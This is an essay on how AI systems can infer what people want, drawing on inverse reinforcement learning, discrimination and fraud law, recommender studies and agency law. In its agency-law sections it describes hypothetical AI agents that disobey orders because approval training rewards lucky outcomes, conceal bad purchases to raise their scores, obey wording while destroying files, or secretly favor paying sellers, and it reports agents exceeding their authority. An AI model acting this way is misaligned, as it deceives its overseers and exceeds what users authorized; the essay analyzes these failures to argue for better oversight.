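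The first three steps hold for any programming language that can express these operations briefly. The fourth is a plausible conjecture. Even without it, we can't use simplicity to distinguish what the driver wants from the exact opposite.

This is less serious than it sounds, because people regularly judge each other's wants and mistakes and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what humans tend to want and what counts as a mistake, which people could not have learned from behavior alone. Asking the driver doesn't remove the need for these assumptions, because her answer is also behavior. Her answer helps only if the system already assumes that people usually answer such questions honestly.

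The presumption about natural consequences is an assumption of this kind, though Armstrong and Mindermann do not discuss it. If they are right, courts had to start from something like it. The fault in *Smith* was that evidence of what a sane, capable man had actually foreseen could not rebut the presumption.

### How wrong can a behavior model be?

A designer who has to make an assumption will hope that a nearly correct one is good enough. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines when a system that uses one behavior model to interpret behavior that another model produced will still learn a reward function with the same best course of action as the true one.

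A system that assumes people always choose the best action tolerates no error in that assumption. With the exponential model, the system still finds the best course of action if people take the best actions most often and every other action at least occasionally, whatever the exact probabilities. Even if the designer sets the wrong value of β, the parameter for how consistently people choose the better option, the system still ranks all courses of action correctly. But both models fail if the designer is wrong about what actions lead to, or about the discount factor, which measures how much less a reward is worth for each step of delay.

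That analysis counted any difference in the best course of action as a failure, however small. A later paper, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measures the size of the error and finds that even a tiny mistake about the discount factor or the effects of actions can make it very large. To see why, imagine that each situation *s* carries a bonus Φ(*s*), which a person receives on arriving there, discounted by one step, and pays back on leaving:

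$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here *s* is the situation in which the person takes action *a*, *s′* is the one that follows, and γ is the discount factor. Over a whole sequence of actions, the bonuses cancel except for the one at the start, which the person can't affect, so *R* and *R′* produce the same behavior. Suppose the system assumes that γ is 0.99 when the person's is 0.98. It might settle on a reward function containing a bonus of 1,000 that would cancel at 0.99. At 0.98, a hundredth of that bonus remains, and those 10 units would outweigh a real preference worth 1. Because the bonuses can be any size, any error in γ, however small, can cause this problem.

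These worst cases show that a designer can't guarantee a good estimate, but the typical estimate may be much better. Restricting the reward functions that a system considers may also exclude the dangerous ones, provided the true one remains. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavior models caused large errors, but better models reduced them. Horter and colleagues cite the same experiments as evidence that modeling people's systematic errors can work better than assuming perfect rationality. So a behavior model is worth improving even if it will never be exactly right.

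### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that a designer can't test a behavior model just by checking how well it fits the data. The exponential model can fit any behavior perfectly, as long as every action has some chance of occurring. The system sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability. If the driver takes the lane 90 percent of the time, the lane gets a reward of −0.11 and the other road gets −2.30, and with β = 1 the model reproduces her choices exactly. The model would fit equally well if she had never heard of the other road and took it only by accident.

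Rawat and Rust point out that this trivial estimate generally differs from the true reward when choices affect the future. The 2025 paper obtains a single answer by fixing the value of a reference action, such as doing nothing. But if people don't follow the exponential model, that answer may not be what they want.

The trivial estimate still ranks possible plans correctly if the model holds and the environment stays the same. It becomes unreliable when something changes, for instance if the assistant has to predict what the driver will do after the council closes the lane. Rawat and Rust suggest experiments that show how people's behavior changes in different environments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly concludes that recovering more precise rewards requires extra environments or extra restrictions. But observing someone of unknown rationality in more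 environments does not necessarily resolve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace the behavior model with a weaker assumption. The designer states only how far each person may fall short of the best possible result. The system then rules out every reward function under which anyone would have exceeded their limit. Observing more people can only narrow the set of remaining reward functions, and a few imperfect people with different weaknesses may narrow it a great deal. The method depends on the stated limits being correct. It also needs further restrictions to rule out a reward function that values everything equally, which would describe a person with no preferences.

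*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies people who misperceive the results of their choices. Suppose half the meals at a restaurant are good, and a diner remembers all the good ones correctly but 40 percent of the bad ones as good. She will behave exactly like an unbiased diner at a restaurant where 70 percent of the meals are good. An observer who sees only where she eats gets no evidence about whether she is biased, no matter how long they watch.

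That proof covers a bias that stays the same whatever the person believes. With confirmation bias, people discount bad results more heavily the surer they are that a choice is good. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can expose this bias by arranging a run of bad results. An unbiased diner gives up on the restaurant, while a biased diner who is already confident in it keeps going back. It is still unknown whether watching alone could reveal this bias.

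This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the observer compares two kinds of diner that the researchers described in advance. The intervention is also unpleasant for the customer. Telling the driver about the new road is gentler, since it changes only what she knows.

### A presumption that evidence can defeat

The legal history supports starting with a presumption that people know and accept the obvious effects of their acts, provided that evidence can defeat it. A fixed assumption gives the alternative a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. Suppose instead that the assistant allows a 5 percent chance that the driver doesn't know about the new road. If it then learns that her map is two years old, and a map that old is 20 times as likely for someone who doesn't know about the road as for someone who does, the chance rises to 51 percent.

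A good explanation of the act should also be able to defeat the presumption. In *R v Steane* (1947), a jury had convicted a man of acting with intent to assist the enemy, although he said he had acted under duress, to save his wife and children. The appeal judges held that if the evidence left room for more than one view of his intention, the prosecution had to prove the intent it alleged. Kilmuir dismissed *Steane* in *Smith* as "a very special case", but section 8 brought the law of murder closer to it.

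*Sandstrom* suggests that an AI system should also record when it has presumed a preference and what evidence would defeat that presumption, though the case's constitutional reasons concern criminal trials. Montana's courts regarded the presumption of intention as weak, but the jurors heard only that the law presumed it. Similarly, one component of an AI system may assume that the driver prefers the lane and store this as a preference, and another may then treat it as an established fact.

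The law offers less help with the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. Section 8 requires jurors to consider all the evidence but gives no method for inferring a person's state of mind from it. Jurors rely on a shared sense of how people behave, which no statute sets out for a designer to copy. That sense also varies, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. A language model trained on human writing has probably learned many of these assumptions, including conflicting ones, but behavior alone can't show which are right.

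## How do courts find a purpose or agreement that people have reason to hide?

Courts look for conduct that would be strange if the innocent explanation were true. An employer who rejects an applicant because of his race will usually give another reason. A debtor who wants to keep property from creditors may call a transfer a sale, and companies that fix prices seldom put the agreement in writing. American law has a method for each situation, and courts must apply it to evidence that someone may have arranged to mislead them.

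### The employer's reason

The U.S. Supreme Court's *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973) concerned Green, a Black mechanic laid off in 1964 by an aircraft manufacturer in St. Louis. Green protested that the company's employment practices were racist, and he and other activists illegally blocked the roads to its plant with their cars at the morning shift change. When the company advertised for mechanics the next summer, Green applied, and the company turned him down because of the protests.

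Green sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate because of race. The Supreme Court set out three steps for such cases:

1. The applicant makes an initial case. He can do this by showing that he belongs to a racial minority, that he applied for a vacancy and was qualified for it, and that the employer rejected him and kept looking for people with his qualifications.
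2. The employer gives a legitimate reason for the rejection. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine*, it only has to explain the reason clearly, and doesn't have to prove it.
3. The applicant gets a chance to show that this reason is a pretext, meaning a cover for discrimination.

The first step rules out two common innocent explanations, that the applicant wasn't qualified and that there was no job. The second makes the employer commit to an explanation that the applicant can test. The Court suggested that Green look for white workers whom the company had kept or hired even though they had taken part in similar illegal acts. Lawyers call such people comparators. The employer's stated reason applies to them as much as to the claimant, but the reason the claimant suspects does not.

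Judge Tjoflat (2025), in *Ismael v. Roundtree*, describes unusually good comparators, people who had done much the same thing as the plaintiff but had not made a complaint like his. Ahmed Ismael, an Iraqi-born sheriff's deputy in Georgia, complained that a senior officer kept calling him a terrorist. Eight days later the sheriff fired him for driving his patrol car to ask about a job with another force and then to an interview there. Former colleagues swore that they had often run personal errands in patrol cars, that supervisors knew, and that nobody had punished them.

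Brandon Holloway had much weaker evidence in the Fifth Circuit's *Holloway v. Procter & Gamble Manufacturing Company* (2026), and he lost. He said the company had treated coworkers of other races more leniently, but admitted that he based this on how he and other people felt. He also argued that the company had become harsher after he complained of discrimination. But an audit at about the time of his complaint had reported a second breach of the company's purchasing rules, which could explain the change equally well.

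Comparators can mislead in both directions. If a court accepts a loose match, it may blame race for a difference that has another cause. If it insists on a near-perfect match, an employee in a small workplace may have no comparator. Law360's *Justices Turn Away Mexican American Teacher's Bias Suit* reports on a teacher who lost because he had not shown that teachers of other races were treated better. The lack of a comparator doesn't show that an employer was fair, since perhaps nobody else was in the same position.

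Disproving the stated reason may not be enough to prove a hidden one either. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the trial judge disbelieved a halfway house's reasons for firing a Black supervisor but thought the true motive might have been a personal grudge. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a factfinder who disbelieves the employer may infer discrimination but doesn't have to. This permissive inference seems right because people also lie to hide motives that are merely embarrassing.

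### The test since 2025

In *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Services* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected a requirement that lower courts had added to the first step. Marlean Ames, a straight woman, lost a promotion to a lesbian colleague and then lost her existing post to a gay man. The lower courts required extra evidence from her because they assumed that few employers discriminate against a majority. The Supreme Court repeated that the first step was never meant to be "rigid, mechanized, or ritualistic".

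Before *Ames*, Justice Thomas (2025) had objected in *Hittle v. City of Stockton* when the Court declined to review another discrimination case that March. In *Ames* he argued that judges had invented the three-step test and that it confused them. His best point is that Title VII lets an employee win if race was one motive among several, but the third step requires her to prove that the employer's reason was false. Tjoflat makes a similar point about Ismael, who did drive the patrol car to the interview. An employer's reason can be true and still not be enough to explain the firing. Tjoflat's court did not decide whether the sheriff had retaliated, and sent the case back for the trial judge to consider all the evidence together.

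The test has survived so far. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workers Chip Away at Decades-Old Workplace Bias Test in Courts*, two other federal appeals courts have relaxed the third step. The Fifth Circuit still considers itself bound by the test, though two of the three judges in Holloway said they would welcome a chance to revisit it. The Supreme Court declined to take up the question in January 2026 (Adler-Paindiris, Burnette and Shields, 2026, *What To Know As Courts Rethink McDonnell-Douglas*). It has since rejected a Black career counselor's request to consider it.

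### Pierce's sheep

In *Twyne's Case* (1601), Pierce owed £400 to Twyne and £200 to another creditor, who sued him. While the suit was pending, Pierce secretly signed over everything he owned, worth about £300, to Twyne. But he kept the goods, sold some of them, and sheared the sheep among them and put his own mark on them. An English statute of 1571 made transfers void if the debtor meant to hinder or defraud creditors.

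Pierce's debt to Twyne was real, so he might simply have been paying it. That doesn't explain why Twyne let him go on treating the sheep as his own. The Court of Star Chamber listed six signs of fraud, which lawyers came to call badges:

- Pierce gave away everything, without keeping back even his clothes.
- He stayed in possession and used the goods as his own.
- He made the transfer in secret.
- He made it while a creditor was suing him.
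- He and Twyne had an understanding that Pierce would keep the benefit of the goods.
- The deed declared that the gift was honest, which honest deeds did not usually bother to do.

Most American states now have a statute based on the Uniform Fraudulent Transfer Act of 1984 or its 2014 revision, the Uniform Voidable Transactions Act. Section 4(b) lists eleven factors for a court to consider. Several come almost directly from *Twyne's Case*, and others include a transfer to a relative or other insider, an inadequate price and the debtor's insolvency. According to the drafters' comments, these factors are evidence of intent but do not create a presumption of fraud.

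Counting badges of fraud can overstate the evidence when the badges tend to occur together. Suppose a mother gives her house to her daughter and goes on living there. She displays three badges: she has made a transfer to an insider, kept possession and received no payment. If a court thought each badge three times as likely in a fraud as in an honest transfer and multiplied the ratios, it would get a combined ratio of 27 to 1 for fraud. But almost every parent who makes this kind of gift displays all three badges, so the second and third add very little to the first, and the correct ratio is closer to 3 to 1.

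The list is also public, so a well-advised debtor can sell to a friend instead of a relative, at a plausible price, before anyone sues. Courts using the badges then catch mainly careless debtors and some innocent ones. A second rule in American law partly avoids this problem. If an insolvent debtor transfers property for much less than it is worth, creditors can usually undo the transfer regardless of what the debtor intended.

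### Two gas stations with the same price

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but it lets companies charge the same price without an agreement. Suppose two gas stations face each other across a road and both charge $3.50 a gallon. If one cuts its price to $3.40, the other will see the sign and match it within the hour. Both will then sell about as much gas as before, for ten cents less a gallon. Each owner can work this out without talking to the other, so neither cuts the price. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), the Supreme Court held that parallel behavior like this does not by itself prove an agreement.

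Courts look for "plus factors", meaning evidence that makes an agreement between companies more likely than independent decisions. One is conduct that would hurt a company if it acted alone. Others are a strong motive to conspire and signs of communication, such as a private meeting just before they all raise prices.

*Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) had all three. The manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors and named all eight as recipients, so each knew the others had received the same letter. He demanded that they stop cheaper cinemas from showing major films for less than 25 cents or as part of a double feature. A distributor that complied alone risked losing business to the other seven, but all eight could gain if they all complied. They largely did, which broke sharply from their earlier practice, and the Supreme Court upheld a finding that they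 had agreed.

In *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), American television makers accused their Japanese rivals of conspiring for two decades to drive them out of business by selling sets at a loss in the United States. The Supreme Court held that such plaintiffs need evidence that "tends to exclude the possibility" that the defendants acted independently. Conduct that fits competition and conspiracy equally well isn't enough, just as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 doesn't change the odds. The majority also thought the alleged plan made little economic sense, because the companies would have to lose money for years in the hope of a monopoly they still didn't have. It was wary of mistaking price cuts for evidence of conspiracy, because competition is supposed to lower prices.

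Four justices dissented, partly because they thought the majority was weighing evidence that belonged to a jury. Their objection is reasonable, because a judge who starts with the wrong economic theory may dismiss a real conspiracy as implausible. Self-interest is also an unreliable test. The gas station owner keeps his price high because he anticipates his rival's response, though he seems to be passing up customers. Companies can learn to communicate in ways that look like ordinary business. In 1992 the Justice Department sued eight airlines, alleging that they had negotiated fares by posting and withdrawing future prices in a shared computer system.

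### Conduct that fits only one explanation

Ismael's errand, Pierce's sheep and the Texas film terms all had innocent explanations, but each explanation implied something else that didn't happen. If the sheriff had cared about errands, he would have punished other deputies for them too, and if Pierce had paid his debt in sheep, Twyne would have taken them. This reasoning works only if the court has thought of the right alternatives, which is why the personal grudge in *Hicks* matters so much.

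An AI assistant can use the same reasoning without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing. Suppose a listener gives a song a thumbs-up and then skips it every time it plays. If she liked the song, she would probably let it play. If the thumbs-up meant "more from this band", she would skip this song but play the band's others, so the assistant should check whether she plays them.

*Hicks* suggests a limit on what an AI system should infer from a doubtful excuse. Suppose a user tells her assistant to decline a dinner because she has to work, but her calendar is empty that evening. The assistant has good reason to doubt the excuse, but it shouldn't record that she dislikes the host, because she may be tired, short of money or shy.

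### Liking a song you hate

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people change their behavior to influence what a recommender shows them later. They compare two kinds of user. A naive user responds to each item in whatever way she enjoys most at the time. A strategic user chooses her responses to maximize her expected enjoyment over the whole period:

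$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}U(Z_t,B_t)\right]$$

Here *Z*ₜ is the item she sees at time *t*, *B*ₜ is her response, *U* is her enjoyment, and π is her rule for responding. The expectation depends on how she *believes* the algorithm works. If *T* is 1, she has no future to plan for and behaves like the naive user.

Suppose hearing a song to the end is worth 2 units to a listener and skipping it is worth nothing. She expects that if she listens, the system will later play five similar songs, each worth half a unit less to her than what she would otherwise hear. She would gain 2 units now and lose 2.5 later, so she skips a song she enjoys. A system built on the assumption that she is naive will infer that she dislikes it.

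According to the model, a strategic user will behave differently if her beliefs about the algorithm change, or if she has more to gain from later recommendations. The researchers varied both. They recruited 750 people, of whom 657 remained in the analysis, and built a music player with buttons for liking, disliking and skipping songs. Half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, and the others heard that the study was about the general population's taste. After a five-minute warm-up, the researchers told a third of the participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, another third that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest nothing about this. In fact, the player chose songs at random throughout.

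People who heard that likes mattered used the two rating buttons on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who heard that listening time mattered. Those expecting recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who weren't, and made 3.0 more skips within a song's first five seconds. People over 35 also adapted their behavior.

One objection is that participants were just doing what the experimenters seemed to want. Cen and colleagues reply that the listening-time group rated fewer songs than the uninformed group, although its instructions never mentioned ratings, and that people expecting recommendations used the player's other controls more, which nobody had told them to do. These are good replies, but learning that likes mattered had about the same effect whether or not people expected recommendations. If they were acting only to improve their own recommendations, we would expect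 a larger effect among those who thought they would receive some. Some participants may simply have been trying to make themselves clear.

In a survey afterward, about 47 percent of participants described behaving strategically on real platforms, 28 percent did not, and the other answers were unclear. These figures are rough, because ChatGPT classified the answers and its results varied a good deal over ten attempts. One person who wanted more punk gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, explaining that "sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm". Others browsed privately, or kept separate accounts so that a friend's video wouldn't affect their recommendations. One YouTube user clicked "like" on things they disliked, to be unpredictable.

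A designer could add the expected effect on later recommendations to the value of each action in the exponential behavior model. But the system would need information about what each user believes about the algorithm, just as the navigation assistant needed information about whether the driver had heard of the new road. It may be easier to provide separate buttons for "I like this song" and "play more like this", so that people can express one without implying the other.

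### Should a system treat its users as suspects?

AI systems should not treat ordinary users like Pierce, who was hiding property from a creditor. A listener who hides a guilty pleasure from a music service owes it nothing and may have a good reason for keeping it private, and the service is supposed to be working for her. Unlike an employer or a debtor in court, she also rarely gets a chance to dispute what the system infers about her. If she opens a private window, the system should not try to work out what she was hiding.

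Suspicion would also produce many mistakes. Suppose one user in a hundred is hiding a harmful purpose, and a test catches 90 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of everyone else. Among 10,000 users, it would flag 90 who are hiding a harmful purpose and 495 who aren't, so about 85 percent of the people flagged would be innocent. Users who learn about the test may hide more. A sentence about likes changed how people used a music player, and a warning that the system looks for hidden motives could easily have a larger effect.

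The legal methods are more appropriate when users may be harming someone else. If fifty five-star reviews of a restaurant appear within an hour, the owner may have bought them, or a popular newsletter may have just recommended the place. Like the matching prices at the two gas stations, the timing alone fits either explanation. If the accounts were all created on the same day and have all praised the same dentist in another city, the newsletter no longer explains their behavior. Even then, the website should tell the owner what it suspects and consider the response before removing anything.

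## How must an agent read the wishes of the person it acts for?

An agent must do what he reasonably believes his principal wants, given what he knows when he acts. The principal is the person he acts for, such as a stockbroker's client or the owner of a painting that an auctioneer is selling. This duty is the legal rule closest to an AI assistant's task because an agent, unlike a court, interprets someone's wishes while the work is still going on and can usually ask what the principal means.

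The American Law Institute, which also wrote the contracts Restatement, set out the rule in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). Law professor Deborah DeMott was the chief drafter and returned to the subject in a 2014 essay, *The Fiduciary Character of Agency and the Interpretation of Instructions*. AI researchers use "agent" for software that takes actions, such as buying things or editing files, as well as producing text.

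### Section 2.02, clause by clause

Section 2.02, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), defines actual authority, the authority a principal has really given her agent. It starts from her "manifestations", the words and conduct that let him know what she wants. A wish she keeps to herself gives him no authority. He may do what her manifestations state or imply, and whatever is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". If she tells him to drive a package across the country, he may buy gasoline on her behalf. Lawyers call his authority to drive the package express and his authority to buy the gasoline implied.

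In another of Open Casebook's examples, Paul hires Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books. Adam may sign a purchase agreement, because he could hardly buy the books without one. But suppose the seller is Paul's enemy from junior high school and has added a clause that sends any claim about the bullying Paul suffered there to arbitration. Adam has no authority to agree to that clause. In a real 2018 case, a tax and estate planning lawyer signed an arbitration agreement that came with a hospital's admission form, and the court held that the lawyer had no authority to do so.

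An AI assistant has to infer its user's wishes when it books a gym class and must accept the website's terms of use. Accepting rules about canceling the class is incidental to the booking. Waiving the user's right to sue the gym over anything is much harder to defend, even though most people click through such terms themselves.

Under the second subsection, an agent who knows that the principal uses a word in a special sense must read it in that sense. Otherwise he must read her words as a reasonable person in his position would, given the context, the circumstances he has notice of and his duty of loyalty to her. Unlike the objective theory of contract, this test excuses the agent's reasonable mistakes but does not entitle him to profit from the principal's.

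Under the third subsection, the agent's understanding of the principal's objectives must fit what she has told him and what a reasonable person would infer from the circumstances in which she appointed him. He can't assume she has a goal just because he thinks she should.

All of this applies at the moment "when the agent determines how to act". If the principal gives an instruction on Monday and the agent acts on it on Friday, the agent must interpret it using what he knows on Friday. News that arrives on Saturday doesn't make a reasonable decision unauthorized.

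Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, illustrate the rule with a principal who asks an agent to have a document delivered by 10 a.m. the next day for no more than $100. UPS charges $95 and the Postal Service charges $75. The principal didn't name a carrier, but if the mail has been unreliable lately, an agent who picks UPS has probably acted reasonably. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded his authority and may have to pay the extra $50 himself.

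### "Buy no more horses"

DeMott gives "Buy no more horses" as an example of an instruction that looks clear but needs interpreting. Suppose the principal owns a racing stable and the agent buys and sells for her.

A neighbor then offers to lend her a horse for the season, and a man who owes her money offers a mare instead of cash. Neither offer is clearly a purchase. If she gave the order because the stable is full, either animal would be a nuisance. If she gave it because money is short, the loan may be welcome, though feeding the horse would still cost money. If the agent knows that by "horses" she means only racehorses, he can still buy her daughter a pony. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the Restatement's comments, which require him to "infer, in a reasonable manner, what the principal desires to be done".

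Principals sometimes leave an instruction vague on purpose. DeMott points out that the principal may expect the agent, because of his training, to be better able to decide when the time comes, or may think it impossible to list every contingency in advance. "Buy no more horses" sounds instead like a principal taking back a decision she used to delegate.

Suppose that a month later she sells six horses, and the agent hears of a good one at a low price. Her reason for the order may no longer apply, but he is only guessing what it was, and she hasn't withdrawn the order. The change gives him a reason to call her. If he can't reach her and the horse will be gone by evening, he has to decide what she would want. Kolt notes that a reasonable inference can sometimes lead an agent to depart from explicit instructions. Acting on such an inference is risky here, because she can buy another horse next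 month but may not be able to return this one.

If nothing has changed and the agent buys a horse because he thinks the order is foolish, he is disobeying the order rather than interpreting it. An agent must obey lawful instructions, and one who disagrees can argue or resign. DeMott also considers whether an agent may disregard a preference that he thinks is misguided and that doesn't affect the principal's finances, such as a refusal to own gray horses. Software that measured success by the stable's profits would register no loss if it ignored this preference, but the choice belongs to the principal because she owns the stable.

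An agent can also obey every word of the order and still betray her. He might buy a promising colt for himself, using what he learned while working for her, and point out that she has bought no more horses. Or he might remember that she will lose a large deposit unless she completes a purchase she agreed to in the spring, and say nothing as the deadline passes. DeMott argues that the agent's duty of loyalty guides how he reads the instruction. He may not exploit its gaps or ambiguities for his own benefit, or anyone else's, without her consent. The agent who lets the deadline pass gains nothing, but he still breaches a duty to give her facts that he knows she would want. A coding assistant told not to delete any files could likewise obey the wording but destroy their contents by overwriting them with blank pages.

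In most of these situations the agent should ask, and agency law sometimes requires him to. But a principal who must answer a question about every horse might as well buy the horses herself. Asking is most justified when the plausible readings lead to different actions and the wrong one would be hard to undo.

### When the principal applauds

Suppose the agent buys the colt against orders, and the owner is delighted and pays for it. She has ratified the purchase, so the law treats it as if she had authorized it from the start. Ratification generally binds her only if she knew the material facts. If the agent didn't mention the colt's bad leg, she can still object when she finds out.

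Ratifying one purchase doesn't cancel the order, but DeMott observes that an agent whose principal regularly applauds his departures from instructions may reasonably conclude that he has authority to make more of them. Her applause is a manifestation under § 2.02. This makes sense between two people who both know what she is applauding, and she can end the arrangement by telling him to stop.

Her point suggests a problem for AI systems that learn from approval, although she was writing about human agents. Suppose a developer trains a system to manage the stable, and the owner scores each decision after seeing how it turned out. The owner gives 1 point when the system obeys the order, 2 when it buys a horse that does well and −1 when it buys one that does badly. If four horses in five do well, buying earns 1.4 points on average, so training will favor disobedience even though the owner never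 withdrew the order. If the system can also conceal the bad purchases, so that the owner scores them as obedience, the average rises to 1.8.

The rules on ratification suggest a remedy. People who rate an AI agent's work should see the information it had and the risks it took, as well as the result. The developer should also ask them separately whether they are glad the agent did this and whether it may do the same again without asking. Ordinary approval ratings combine the two answers, so a system trained on them may treat thanks for one lucky purchase as permission to make another without asking.

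### Agency law for software

Riedl and Desai compare implied authority with value alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human values even when their instructions are incomplete. Both address the problem that nobody can list everything an agent should and shouldn't do. In one real case, a shopping bot paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees. A user who asks for groceries probably implies that she wants a good price. But after an outbreak of bird flu, the agent has to decide whether she would rather pay more or go without eggs.

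They think current training already makes AI systems better at filling such gaps but neglects two other duties of human agents. One is loyalty. Suppose a user wants an item for less than $500, and her assistant finds it at $425 and $450. It buys the more expensive one because the company behind the assistant has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within her limit, so she may never know that she lost $25. The other duty is disclosure, which means telling outsiders whom the agent acts for. A restaurant may accept a booking from a regular customer's assistant but not from a bot that resells tables.

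Kolt considers a much more open instruction, to "make $1 million" on a retail website within a few months, starting with $100,000. The user hasn't said which website to use, what to sell or how to advertise. Kolt describes authority as "a dynamic and iterative process of interpretation and interaction", and suggests training AI agents to remain uncertain about their principals' goals, since an uncertain agent is more likely to ask. Another suggestion is a rebuttable presumption of disloyalty, under which an AI agent would have to explain how its actions serve the user. That seems reasonable when the agent is choosing between two sellers and one of them is paying the company, but it would be tedious for every email.

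### An agent with nothing to lose

A human agent who overspends on postage may have to pay the difference. Riedl and Desai warn against treating software as equivalent to a human agent because it has no money or career to protect. Kolt adds that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling agents, may not work well on systems that make decisions very quickly, on a large scale and in ways nobody can interpret.

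This objection weakens agency law as a means of controlling AI agents more than as a guide to interpreting instructions. A developer can train and test a system on how well it interprets instructions even if the system has nothing to lose. But the threat of having to pay for a mistake also makes a human agent check with the principal when he is unsure, and something has to replace that threat for an AI agent. Making the company that supplies the AI agent pay for the agent's mistakes would at least give the company a reason to make it ask.

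Riedl and Desai are fairly optimistic that existing online payment systems will limit the damage. A bank can often reverse a payment, and a seller will refuse an order that exceeds the user's credit limit. These safeguards work best against large, obvious mistakes. A $5,000 credit limit, for example, would not prevent an agent from buying a $31 box of eggs.

A related difficulty is that § 2.02 depends on what the agent knows, and Kolt points out that determining what an AI system "knows" is an open scientific problem. Designers may be able to avoid part of this problem by recording which messages and files the system had when it acted, then asking what a reasonable person with the same material would have understood.

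### Serving the developer and the user

AI assistants also take instructions from more than one party. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, explains that the models should follow a chain of command covering OpenAI, the developers who build on its models, and users. A human agent may act for two parties with conflicting interests only if both know about it and agree. Kolt observes that AI agents don't by default show users the single-minded loyalty that the law expects of an agent.

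Riedl and Desai sensibly distinguish a shop's chatbot from an assistant that a platform offers as the user's own shopper. If the chatbot is instructed to describe the shop's product and not discuss a competitor's, it is behaving like a salesperson, and the customer can see that it works for the shop. If the platform hid the same instruction in the user's assistant, a human agent in the assistant's position would breach the duty of loyalty by following it.

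A developer can limit what an assistant does without making it disloyal to the user. An assistant that refuses to help with a bomb threat withholds nothing an honest agent would have provided, since a principal can't authorize a crime. But a secret preference for one seller is disloyal because it distorts how the assistant reads the user's wishes. If she asks for an item under $500, for example, the assistant might treat that limit as permission to spend more than it needs to.

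Even if everyone accepted a duty of loyalty to users, someone would still have to build AI agents that could fulfill it. Kolt concedes that translating the duty for AI agents is, on some level, the alignment problem. Agency law describes a good agent in detail, but it has always relied on agents being people who already understand what other people want.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that as models take more consequential actions, they must understand people's intentions well enough to handle situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection covers how earlier conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what someone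 wants.

The result is close to § 2.02 in several respects. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), models should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. They should use what they know about the user without generalizing too far from it or overriding the details of a request. If a request is ambiguous, they should cover the possible meanings where they can and ask where they need to. They also shouldn't get around a prohibition by delegating the task or acting indirectly. The agent who buys the colt in his own name would break this rule.

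The Spec is more explicit than the Restatement about agents who think they know better than the person they act for. It warns against a model that only follows instructions literally or "optimizes for immediate approval", and equally against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Its example is a user's angry email. The model can point out that she may regret it and help her reconsider, but it must not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made. An agent makes the same error if he buys a horse because he is sure the owner would agree if she thought about it.

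Context can affect how a model carries out a request without appearing in the result. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. She mentioned in another conversation that she is pregnant, and the message should leave that out. Human agents have a similar duty not to use a principal's confidential information for other people's purposes.

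Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. That is a fair test of any such document, and the example "Buy no more horses" is useful because its answer depends on the facts. Mowshowitz also regrets that users can now override the principle on controlling side effects.

Anthropic's constitution describes how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, which is roughly the standard § 2.02 sets for a person. Agency law combines the two approaches, since an agent must obey specific instructions and read them as a loyal person would.

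Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to do more than anyone had authorized.

### Can software verify what a user intended?

Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that a program can verify whether an AI agent's action follows the rules but can only estimate whether the action is what the user wanted. Such a program often checks an agent's proposed action before it takes effect. Checking a rule, such as a budget limit or a list of permitted files, gives a yes-or-no answer that anyone can confirm later, but nobody can observe the user's intention, even afterward.

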